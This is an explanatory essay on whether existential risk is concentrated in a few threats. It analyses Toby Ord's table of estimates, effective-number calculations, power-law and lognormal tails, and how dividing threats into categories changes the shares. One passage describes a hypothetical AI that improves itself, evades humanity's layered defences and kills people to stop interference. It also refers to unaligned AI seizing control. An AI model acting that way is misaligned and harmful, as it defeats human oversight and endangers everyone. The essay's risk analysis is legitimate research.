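# Is existential risk concentrated in one or two threats? Heavy-tailed distributions and the record of past catastrophes

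## Existential risk and the claim that one or two threats hold most of it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of the definition includes disasters that people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people born afterwards have very poor lives. The damage must be worldwide as well as permanent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) limits the category to risks that are both global and terminal, and classes a genocide that annihilates a single people as terminal but local.

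Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a stated period. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, estimates it at 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. People who make such estimates generally divide the total among threats, which are kinds of causes, such as nuclear war. In many published estimates the risk is concentrated, meaning that one or two threats account for most of it. These are usually artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a pathogen that someone has deliberately altered or built. People disagree about whether to expect this concentration and what past wars, famines and epidemics can show about it.

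A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that, unlike an existential catastrophe, need not be permanent. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites two: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed, and the death of a tenth of the world's population, which the Global Challenges Foundation uses. COVID-19 passes the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), puts its deaths at more than 25 million, roughly 0.3% of the people alive, and adds that it was not an existential risk.

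Comparisons between threats can be badly wrong if they mix estimates of different severity. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of how researchers estimate these hazards, warns that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others the chance of a collapse or a global catastrophe, and others specify no severity at all. For example, Aird (2020), a database of published risk estimates compiled by Michael Aird, records Ord as putting the chance of an all-out nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential at 2%. Together, these imply a 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys that potential. Anyone who compared the 5% with somebody else's figure for extinction by AI would overstate the risk from nuclear war by a factor of fifty.

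A base rate is how often events of a given class have happened per unit of time. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per century for impacts by kilometre-wide asteroids, which astronomers estimate from the historical record and from tracking objects in the sky. A reference class is the set of past cases treated as comparable to the present one. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord used the 2,000 or so centuries of *Homo sapiens* as his reference class for extinction by natural causes. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower than 1%. He applied this argument only to natural risks and assumed that they have not been rising. It does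 not extend to viruses designed in a laboratory, because humans have not lived with them for 2,000 centuries.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known case of concentrated risk is the table of estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reprints in full. His total of 1 in 6 made headlines when the book came out, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) describes it as influential since, most recently in a speech by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh. The last column below adds each threat's share, which is its probability divided by the sum of all the threats' probabilities. AI's share, for instance, is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 53%.

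| Existential catastrophe via | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
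| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000005% |
| *Ord's total for natural risks* | 1 in 10,000 | |
| *Ord's total for anthropogenic risks* | 1 in 6 | |
| *Ord's total for all risks* | 1 in 6 | |

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) explains most of Ord's unclear labels. "Unaligned" AI mainly means a system that pursues goals at odds with those of the people who built it, though Aird could not establish exactly which AI disasters Ord meant to include. "Other environmental damage" includes the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" consists of lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical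 scientific experiments. Ord leaves natural pandemics out of the total for natural risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

In Ord's table, unforeseen risks tie with engineered pandemics for second place, behind AI. The entry for unforeseen risks is an allowance for human-made dangers that nobody has yet identified. Some such allowance is hard to avoid. As 80,000 Hours points out, people asked in 1900 to name the greatest risks to civilisation would probably not have mentioned nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or AI. But the tie means that the table's top two threats are AI and either engineered pandemics or a category that names no specific threat.

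He rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. He broke the AI figure down for Wiblin and colleagues into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His corresponding figures for nuclear war are 5% and 2%, so he thinks the creation of such an intelligence is ten times as likely as nuclear war, and ten times as likely to lead to existential catastrophe if it happens. He rates engineered pandemics over 300 times as risky as natural ones, mainly because of intent. A natural pathogen is under no evolutionary pressure to kill every host, whereas a weapons programme or an omnicidal cult might be trying to do that.

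Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, and said he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. In the table's caption he wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make against the threats, and he says they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Aird thought even the factor of three was surprisingly confident for such a subject, and suspected that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after a decade of study. Four years later, Ord judged that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, saying that the old ones were rounded and none had moved far.

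### The arithmetic of the table

The eleven entries sum to 0.190, and the four largest account for 0.187 of that. The other seven, which include nuclear war and climate change, make up less than 2% of the sum. AI alone makes up about 53%, and adding either engineered pandemics or unforeseen risks brings the share to about 70%.

A single number for the whole spread is useful for comparing one set of estimates with another. The effective number of threats is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

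N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If *n* threats have equal shares, each share is 1/*n*, the squares add up to 1/*n*, and N is simply *n*. If one threat has everything, N is 1. Squaring makes the big shares count for most of the result and the tiny ones for almost nothing, so nobody can make risk look spread out by listing more kinds of exploding star. In Ord's table the squares are about 0.277 for AI, 0.031 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, and 0.011 for the other anthropogenic risks. The rest barely register. The total is 0.350, and N is about 2.9. Eleven entries are thus about as concentrated as three equal threats would be. (How finely the author divides the threats affects this number too.)

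There is a small puzzle in the totals. A sum of 0.190 is about 1 in 5.3, and Ord's stated total is 1 in 6, or 0.167. Part of the gap is overlap. Adding probabilities counts twice any future in which two of the threats would each have brought about a catastrophe. If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is one minus the chance that all of them fail to:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × …) = 1 − 0.822 = 0.178

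That is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Overlap accounts for about half of the gap and rounding for the rest. If the threats tend to occur together, for example because a world that governs one technology badly is likely to govern the next one badly, the overlap is larger and the combined total is even lower.

One could also read the entries as mutually exclusive, each giving the chance that a particular threat is the one that causes the catastrophe. They should then add up to the stated total of 1 in 6, and rounding would have to explain the whole difference. It easily could, since Ord says he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. The choice of reading makes little difference here, but the gap between the sum and the stated total is the reason for dividing by the sum when working out shares. Dividing by 1 in 6 would give AI 60%, and the shares would add up to 114%.

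### What hangs on the shares

Ord concluded from the large gaps between his estimates that choosing the right risks to work on matters a great deal, and that the estimated total depends heavily on the few largest risks, which are among the least well understood. Tripling his figure for nuclear war would raise the sum of his estimates from 0.190 to 0.192, while tripling his figure for AI would raise it to 0.390. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said that most of humanity's efforts should go to current and future human-made risks.

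A threat's share of the risk is only one input to such decisions, since 80,000 Hours, for example, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are, and the share bears only on scale. Still, funding is distributed much as someone who believed in concentrated risk would expect. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body concerned with global catastrophic risks, recommended for funding in 2025, and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. That is a ratio of about 12 to 1, whereas the ratio between Ord's risk estimates for AI and engineered pandemics is 3 to 1. Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, committed 168 million dollars to AI safety work in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*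 lists it at 400 million for 2025 and an expected 1 billion for 2026. Work on nuclear arms reduction, by contrast, lost funding. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of that field's funding, pulled out, and that experts had to leave for other careers.

None of this shows that the funders based their spending proportions on Ord's table, or that those proportions are wrong. A threat with a small share of the risk can still justify spending if work on it is cheap or neglected. It may also be hard to direct money at a large share, because nobody can fund a programme against a danger that nobody has thought of. Aird suggests that the large entry for unforeseen risks instead favours broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, which would help against many threats.

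### Whether, which and when

Someone deciding where to put effort needs to know whether existential risk is concentrated, which threat accounts for most of it, and when it arises. People often argue for answers to all three together, but evidence for one answer may not support the others.

Errors within Ord's own margin could change which threat is largest without changing how concentrated the risk is. If his estimate was three times too high for AI and three times too low for engineered pandemics, the two figures would swap. The sum would still be 0.190, the top two would still hold 70% of it and the effective number would still be 2.9, but the largest threat would be engineered pandemics. Concentration also changes little if the AI figure is cut by a factor of 100, to the level of nuclear war, and the other figures stay the same. The top two, now engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks,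 then hold 73% of a smaller sum, and the effective number is 3.1.

A critic who refuted the case for AI risk would therefore not have shown that risk is evenly spread. Likewise, a general argument for expecting a few threats to dominate is not evidence that AI is one of them. Proving that AI is the worst threat would not establish concentration either, because if ten other threats were nearly as bad, AI would hold only about a tenth of the total. The degree of concentration also depends on how accurate the AI estimate is. If the AI figure were a factor of three lower and nothing else changed, AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats would each hold 27% of the total, and the effective number of threats would rise to 4.1. If it were a factor of three higher, AI would hold 77% and the effective number would fall to 1.6.

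An estimate of risk over a century leaves open when in the century the danger comes. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that he thought AI posed the most risk at the moment, especially for this decade, but that he did not know what the biggest risk would be in seventy years. His 2020 table does not imply the part about this decade, because its 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers the whole century and fits very different timings. Suppose that every other risk is spread evenly over the hundred years. If all the AI risk falls in the first thirty years, AI accounts for about 79% of the risk in that period. If it all falls later, AI accounts for none of the risk in those thirty years, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats are the largest, at 37% each.

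## What "heavy-tailed" means, and when it makes one threat dominate

Loosely speaking, a quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are rare but very large, as with the populations of cities. If existential risk is heavy-tailed, a few threats might account for most of it, and this argument would not depend on any particular claim about AI or pandemics. But "heavy-tailed" can describe several different distributions, and most of them don't directly bear on whether one threat dominates.

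### Four distributions that can have a heavy tail

In discussions of existential risk, "heavy-tailed" can refer to:

- the severity distribution, which is how the death tolls of events of one kind, such as wars, vary from event to event;
- the across-threat distribution, which is how the probability of existential catastrophe varies from one threat to another;
- one person's uncertainty about the probability of one threat;
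- the spread of answers when many people estimate the same probability.

Severity distributions often have heavy tails. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist incidents in which most of the spread in deaths fitted a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, which uses data on conflicts from 1400 to 2000, attributes 98.8% of conflict deaths, measured against world population, to annual tolls of at least 0.01% of humanity. People's estimates of existential risk can also vary enormously. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) reports that the highest and lowest answers to some survey questions differ by eleven orders of magnitude, a factor of about 100 billion.

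A threat's share of the risk depends only on the across-threat distribution, and a heavy tail in another distribution, such as the severity of events, does not determine its shape. Suppose ten threats have the same extremely heavy-tailed severity distribution and their events happen equally often. One event might kill a million times as many people as another, but every threat is equally likely to produce the event that kills everyone, so each accounts for 10% of the risk and the effective number of threats is 10. Now suppose each threat either kills everyone or does nothing, and the ten probabilities of killing everyone are 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Death tolls within a threat no longer vary, but the most likely threat accounts for 90% of the risk.

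How much experts disagree can also differ from how uncertain each of them is. A hundred experts might each be certain of their estimate of the risk from AI, with half saying 1 in 5 and the other half 1 in a million. Or all hundred might say 1 in 1,000 while admitting that the truth could be a hundred times higher or lower. In either case, we still wouldn't know how the risk from AI compares with the risk from nuclear war, so we couldn't work out AI's share of the total risk.

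Uncertainty can still affect the shares through averaging. Suppose someone's middle estimate for each of two threats is 1 in 100,000. She is sure of the first figure. Her uncertainty about the second follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of one, so she gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the truth lies within a factor of ten of her middle estimate. The high possibilities pull her average for the second threat up to about 1 in 7,000. If she uses averages, as she should when adding up risks, the second threat accounts for 93% of the pair's total, even though her middle estimates are equal. If she were equally unsure about both threats, both averages would rise by the same factor and the shares would stay at 50%.

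### Power laws and lognormals

Many familiar quantities, such as human height, do not have heavy tails. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest adult man on record was 272 centimetres tall and the shortest 57, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American city, by contrast, had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. The average is therefore a good guide to a man's height but a poor one to a town's population. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the average population of an American city, town or village as 8,226 and call this figure useless for most purposes, because so many people live in places several orders of magnitude larger.

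Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, as a value rises, the chance of exceeding it eventually falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution, each equal increase in the value cuts that chance by the same factor. For example, if death tolls were exponential and one event in ten killed more than 100 people, one in a hundred would kill more than 200 and one in a thousand more than 300.

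In a power law, equal *multiples* reduce the chance by the same factor:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

Here x_min is the smallest value at which the law applies, and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If a is 2, they are a hundred times as rare, and if a is 0.5, only about three times as rare. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

A lognormal distribution is one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed, but each tenfold increase in size reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. In a lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about 16% of values exceed 10. Values above 100 are 7 times as rare as values above 10, values above 1,000 are another 17 times as rare, and values above 10,000 another 43 times. In a power law, those three factors would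 be equal. Over a limited range the two distributions can look almost the same, so they are hard to tell apart in data.

Authors use "heavy-tailed" and "fat-tailed" differently. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reserves "fat-tailed" for distributions that become power laws at large values, a subset of heavy-tailed distributions. By this definition, a lognormal is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids "heavy tails" because he finds it ambiguous, and applies "fat tails" both to power laws and to other extremely thick tails.

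The exponents cause more practical trouble because alpha often stands for either the tail exponent or the density exponent. Many authors describe a power law by its density, meaning how thickly values cluster around x, rather than by the chance of exceeding x. The density falls in proportion to x^(−(a+1)), where a is the tail exponent, so the density exponent is larger by one. When Clauset and colleagues write that alpha typically lies between 2 and 3, they mean the density exponent, so the tail exponent lies between 1 and 2. Corral's alpha of 0.344, for a power law fitted to the death tolls of epidemics, is the tail exponent. Comparing the two alphas directly would exaggerate an already large difference.

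### How much of the sum the largest item holds

Suppose that the probabilities of ten threats follow a power law. We can estimate the largest threat's share by replacing the random values with typical ones. The k-th largest of n values usually lies near the level we expect about k of them to reach. Since the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a), that level is proportional to k^(−1/a). With a = 0.5, the ten values are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/100. These sum to 1.55, so the largest threat holds 1/1.55, or about 65%, of the total.

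| Tail exponent a | Largest of 10 | Top two of 10 | Effective number, 10 threats | Largest of 100 | Effective number, 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 81% | 2.2 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 34% | 51% | 5.5 | 19% | 16 |
| 2 | 20% | 34% | 8.6 | 5% | 67 |

Going from ten threats to a hundred barely changes the first row but changes the last a great deal. At a = 0.5, the extra ninety threats are so small that together they add only 0.09 to a sum of 1.55. At a = 2, the values fall more slowly (1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.5 and so on), so the extra ninety add 13.6 to a sum of 5.0, and the largest threat's share drops by almost three quarters.

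The border is at a = 1. Below it, the sum of the small items approaches a limit as their number grows, so the largest item keeps a roughly fixed part of the total. Above it, the small items eventually far outweigh the largest. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, collects the theorems behind this. For a between 0 and 1, N. H. Bingham and J. L. Teugels proved in 1981 that the average ratio of the sum to the largest item approaches 1/(1 − a). The sum is therefore on average twice the largest item at a = 0.5 and ten times at a = 0.9. G. L. O'Brien had shown in 1980 that the largest item's share shrinks to zero exactly when the distribution has a finite average, which for a power law requires a above 1. Nguyen adds that when there are many items, the largest one's contribution falls steadily as a rises, with no sudden jump between these cases.

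These results are averages over many random draws, but the world contains only one set of threats. Below the border, the largest item's share varies from draw to draw no matter how many items there are. At a = 0.5, with many items, that share averages about 63%, but it exceeds 90% in about one draw in five and falls below half in more than one draw in three. Even if we knew that a was 0.5, we would not know whether to expect one dominant threat or two or three large ones.

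Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, gives a related but different result for sums that are exceptionally large. For any tail exponent below 2, a single item is almost certainly responsible for such a sum. This includes exponents between 1 and 2, for which the largest of many items ordinarily holds only a small share. So if total existential risk were far higher than the usual run of threats would produce, one threat would probably explain the excess. The result gives no reason to expect one threat to dominate when the total is ordinary.

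The 80/20 rule also overstates concentration in a short list. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the top fifth of a population holds four fifths of the total when the density exponent is about 2.16, so a is about 1.16. But the rule describes a very large population, where part of the total belongs to members so large that they are too rare to expect among ten items. For ten threats with the same exponent, the typical-value calculation gives the top two about 46% of the total.

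### A short list does not need a power law

A lognormal distribution always has a finite average, so the largest item's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. With only ten items, the largest can still dominate. The next table repeats the calculation using the typical spacing of ten draws from a bell curve, converted from logarithms back into probabilities.

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Largest divided by smallest, 10 threats | Largest of 10 | Top two of 10 | Effective number, 10 threats | Top two of 100 |
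|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 36% | 55% | 4.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 64% | 82% | 2.2 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.4 million | 90% | 98% | 1.2 | 86% |

Ten lognormal threats with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude are about as concentrated as ten power-law threats with a = 0.5. In both cases the largest threat accounts for just under two thirds of the total, and the effective number is 2.2. The theoretical difference appears only in longer lists. With a hundred threats, the largest power-law threat still accounts for 61% of the total, while the largest lognormal one accounts for about 32%. Corral found a similar resemblance when he simulated 72 lognormal values to match a list of 72 epidemics. The largest value's share of the running total behaved much as it did in the real list, although in theory the lognormal share must eventually fall to zero as more values are added.

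A wide spread among a few threats is therefore enough to concentrate the risk, even if no one has shown that the risks follow a power law. The spread required depends on the number of threats. With a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the top two threats carry more than half the risk if there are ten threats, but 16% if there are a hundred.

The standard deviation is only a rough guide, because the shares depend mainly on how far apart the largest few threats are. The eleven entries in Ord's table have a standard deviation of more than two orders of magnitude, larger than any in the table above. Typical lognormal values with that spread would give an effective number close to 1, but Ord's entries give 2.9. Much of the spread comes from asteroids and stellar explosions at the bottom of his list, while his top four entries are within a factor of five of one another.

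### Why threats might differ so much

Nobody knows the true probability of each threat, so the case that these probabilities vary widely rests on indirect arguments. One starts from how extinction happens, and the others from how dangers and causes of death vary in the historical record.

#### Several barriers have to fail

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is a product:

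p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g is the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that each factor can be extremely small for some threats, and that p is highest when none of them is negligible.

Multiplying independent factors spreads the threats' probabilities further apart, so a few threats can hold most of the risk even if no single factor is heavy-tailed. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal. Three factors may be too few for a close fit to a lognormal, but they still widen the spread. Suppose each factor lies between 1 in 100 and 1, distributed evenly on a logarithmic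 scale. With one factor, the top two of ten threats would typically hold about 58% of the risk. With three, the standard deviation of p is one order of magnitude and the top two typically hold about 82%.

This is the best of the general arguments because it is about the right distribution and follows from what extinction requires. But the numbers depend on unchecked assumptions, most importantly independence. The spread grows if threats that easily get past one barrier also easily get past the others. In the extreme case, where all three factors rise and fall together, the top two threats hold about 92%. The spread shrinks if threats that are more likely to get past one barrier are less likely to get past another. If c and e offset each other exactly, only g would vary, and the top two would be back at 58%.

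Both patterns seem plausible for particular threats. A large asteroid is very unlikely to arrive, but if one did, we would have little chance of containing the damage, so a low c goes with a g close to 1. An intelligent adversary might defeat several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that someone deliberately trying to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans for surviving and act against them. Their example is an AI that improves itself unexpectedly fast and then kills people to stop them interfering. Such a system would get past prevention because nobody foresaw it, past response because it gained power in a single large step, and past resilience because it hunted for survivors. However, they state that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers and between different threats.

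Some influences weaken the defences against many threats at once. Examples include bad global governance and regional wars that damage international cooperation. If such an influence doubled every threat's probability, the total risk would double, but each threat's share of it would stay the same. The influence would concentrate risk only if it raised the probabilities of the leading threats by a larger factor than the rest.

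The argument also applies only to extinction. For a permanent worldwide tyranny, the third layer would need a different meaning, such as the ability to overthrow the regime. One can still write the probability as a product of steps, but there is no reason to assume that those steps vary from threat to threat by the same amount.

The argument is also hard to check against published estimates, because their range alone doesn't show how much the threats' probabilities really differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that gives probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios that could lead to irreversible collapse, a difference of more than 100,000 times. If these were the lowest and highest of ten threats drawn from a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude. But people often estimate such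 probabilities by multiplying uncertain factors, and, as titotal points out, independent errors in the factors produce a lognormal error in the product. These errors would make the estimates differ widely even if the threats' true probabilities did not.

#### Many measures of danger follow power laws

titotal gives a different argument, in order to choose a true across-threat distribution for a simulation of how errors distort the ranking of threats. Many measures of danger follow power laws over some range, including the energy of asteroid impacts, the intensity of solar flares, and deaths in wars and terrorist attacks. The probability of causing extinction is a measure of danger. A power law is therefore a reasonable first model for it.

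The evidence for many claimed power laws is weaker than such lists suggest. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets said to follow power laws. For each, they estimated the exponent and where the power law began, tested whether the data could plausibly have come from it, and compared its fit with alternatives such as the lognormal. Several of the claimed power laws failed. Even when one passed, they thought the result usually showed only that the data were consistent with a power law. titotal cites another study in which only two of 15 apparent power laws in nature held up, along with one double power law. The others were inconclusive or fell away at high values.

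The step from measured dangers to extinction probabilities is weaker still, as titotal acknowledges. Nearly all the examples compare events within one threat, such as small and big earthquakes, whereas a ranking of existential threats compares earthquakes with wars and pandemics. titotal takes some reassurance from terrorism, where a power law seems to hold even though different people carry out attacks in very different ways. But those data cover the sizes of attacks that happened, and the dispute is about the probability of something that has never happened. Two kinds of disaster could have the same distribution of death tolls but different chances of causing extinction, because one happens more often.

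Differences between severity distributions could still make extinction risk vary widely across threats. Take two threats whose events all kill at least 1,000 people and whose death tolls follow power laws, one with a tail exponent of 1 and the other with 0.5. If those laws held all the way up, the chance that an event killed 8 billion people would be about 1 in 8 million for the first and 1 in 2,800 for the second. With equally frequent events, the second threat would be some 2,800 times as likely to cause extinction. Equally heavy tails would not produce this gap. The calculation also extends the power laws far beyond any observed event. *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* warns that doing so often greatly overstates the risk, because tails tend to fall faster further out.

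Even if the analogy holds, it supports less concentration than one might expect. Measured power laws usually have a tail exponent between 1 and 2. With ten threats, the largest would then hold between about 20% and 34% of the risk, and the top two between 34% and 51%. In Ord's table, AI holds 53% and the top two hold 70%. titotal sets the density exponent at 2, the more dangerous end of the usual range, which makes the tail exponent a equal to 1. Someone who mistook that 2 for a tail exponent would expect the largest of ten threats to hold 20% instead of 34%.

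A commenter on titotal's article, dan.pandori, objected that this model makes real threats too similar. The largest of n threats is typically n^(1/a) times the smallest, so with a hundred threats and a = 1 they differ by at most a factor of 100. The commenter thought that the most and least dangerous existential threats must differ by far more than that. titotal replied that the model covers only threats above a minimum probability, and tried a run with a density exponent of 1.5, or a = 0.5, in which the threats spanned seven orders of magnitude. The reply is fair, but the answer still depends heavily on the exponent. The largest of a hundred threats has 19% of the risk when a = 1 and 61% when a = 0.5.

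Better estimates of the threats would not easily settle the exponent either. For a fitted power law with exponent a, Clauset and colleagues give a standard error of about a divided by the square root of the number of data points. If someone knew the exact probabilities of ten threats and estimated a at 1, the standard error would be about 0.3, and values from roughly 0.4 to 1.6 would remain plausible. The largest threat's share would be about 76% at 0.4 and 23% at 1.6. Anyone who knew the ten probabilities could calculate the shares directly, and would need the exponent only to predict threats that were not on the list.

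#### Causes of death differ in size

Comparing causes of mass death with one another gives closer evidence of how risk is distributed across threats. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* collected the largest losses of human life from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. It also found that technological disasters had much smaller death tolls than these five main causes. Causes of death evidently differ in scale, and it would be surprising if existential threats did not.

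But the causes that have killed the most people need not be the most likely to kill everyone. An epidemic can cause many deaths and still leave most people alive, while a danger that has killed nobody might be able to cause extinction. Ord rates the existential risk from engineered pandemics far above that from natural ones, although the historical deaths are overwhelmingly from natural disease. The record therefore supports the idea that causes differ greatly in how many people they kill, but it doesn't show that their ranking or the gaps between them would be the same for extinction.

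Natural threats offer a firmer comparison, because for some of them there is evidence about extinction itself. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that the risk from threats originating outside human civilisation is extremely low, and that the risk from human-made threats is far more uncertain. On Ord's figures, a human-made threat with a probability of 1 in 100 would be thousands of times as likely as an asteroid impact. But whether risk is concentrated in one or two threats or spread over, say, eight depends on whether one human-made threat is much more likely than the others, which a comparison with natural threats would not show.

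### Probabilities stop at 1

Death tolls can range from one to billions, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The distribution of probabilities across threats therefore has a finite average and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. A power law can describe it only over a limited range. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for fitting heavy-tailed distributions, gives a similar example from astrophysics, where speeds cannot exceed the speed of light.

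The limit of 1 on any probability matters little while every threat is far below it. If ten threats follow a power law with a = 0.5 and the smallest is 1 in 1,000, the largest is typically 1 in 10, and its share is the usual 65%. With a hundred threats and the same minimum, the formula gives the largest a probability of 10, which is impossible. If every value above 1 is set to 1, three threats become certain, a few others come close, and the largest share is 17% instead of 61%. So the theorem that the largest item keeps a fixed share however many items there are cannot hold indefinitely for probabilities, because adding more threats eventually brings several of them up to the limit.

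Even so, a power law with its top cut off can be very unequal. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) finds that such distributions tend to be more unequal than many whose tails fall exponentially, and that the inequality grows with the number of orders of magnitude they cover. Probabilities can cover many orders of magnitude because, although they cannot exceed 1, they can be arbitrarily small. An existential threat with a probability of 1 in 10 can therefore account for nearly all the risk if the others are improbable enough.

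## What counts as one threat

The calculations so far have treated each row of Ord's table as one threat, but Ord could have divided the risk differently. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a list of threats is "just kind of one way of cutting up the total amount of risk". The artificial intelligence row is particularly broad. Splitting it into several threats could make existential risk look much less concentrated without changing the estimated probability of any outcome.

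### Splitting AI and merging war

In *The Precipice*, Ord focuses on an AI system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more power to AI systems. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird adds systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to follow instructions, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of working as intended. Aird couldn't tell which of these Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers.

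Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the AI risk comes from loss of control, 25% from misuse, 25% from gradual loss of human influence and 10% from wars between states that AI starts or makes worse. Loss of control then becomes the largest threat, with 21% of the total, and the effective number of threats rises from 2.9 to 6.5. If we then merge nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the AI-driven wars into a single category called "war", that category becomes the largest threat, with 23% of the total.

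| How the risks are divided | Largest category | Its share | Top two | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rows | AI | 53% | 70% | 2.9 |
| AI split 40/25/25/10 | Loss of control | 21% | 39% | 6.5 |
| AI split 70/10/10/10 | Loss of control | 37% | 54% | 4.6 |
| AI split into four equal parts | Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks (tied) | 18% each | 35% | 7.0 |
| Ord's rows, with nuclear war and engineered pandemics merged | AI | 53% | 71% | 2.8 |
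| AI split 40/25/25/10, with the three kinds of war merged | War | 23% | 44% | 5.7 |

Merging nuclear war with engineered pandemics makes the category too broad, since laboratory accidents and attacks by cults then count as war. But the merger matters only if AI has already been split into separate threats. It barely changes Ord's original table, because he assigns so little of the risk to nuclear war.

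Splitting a threat with share s into parts with weights w₁, w₂ and so on replaces s² in the effective-number formula with s²(w₁² + w₂² + …). The weights add up to one, so their squares add up to less than one. Splitting therefore always raises the effective number, and merging always lowers it. But even if AI alone were split into a thousand parts, the effective number would stay below 13.7, because the squared shares of the other rows would still be in the sum.

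Splitting only AI is also unfair, because one could just as well divide engineered pandemics into state weapons, terrorism and laboratory accidents. If every row were split into four equal parts, the effective number would quadruple to 11.4, but AI as a whole would still have three times the risk of engineered pandemics.

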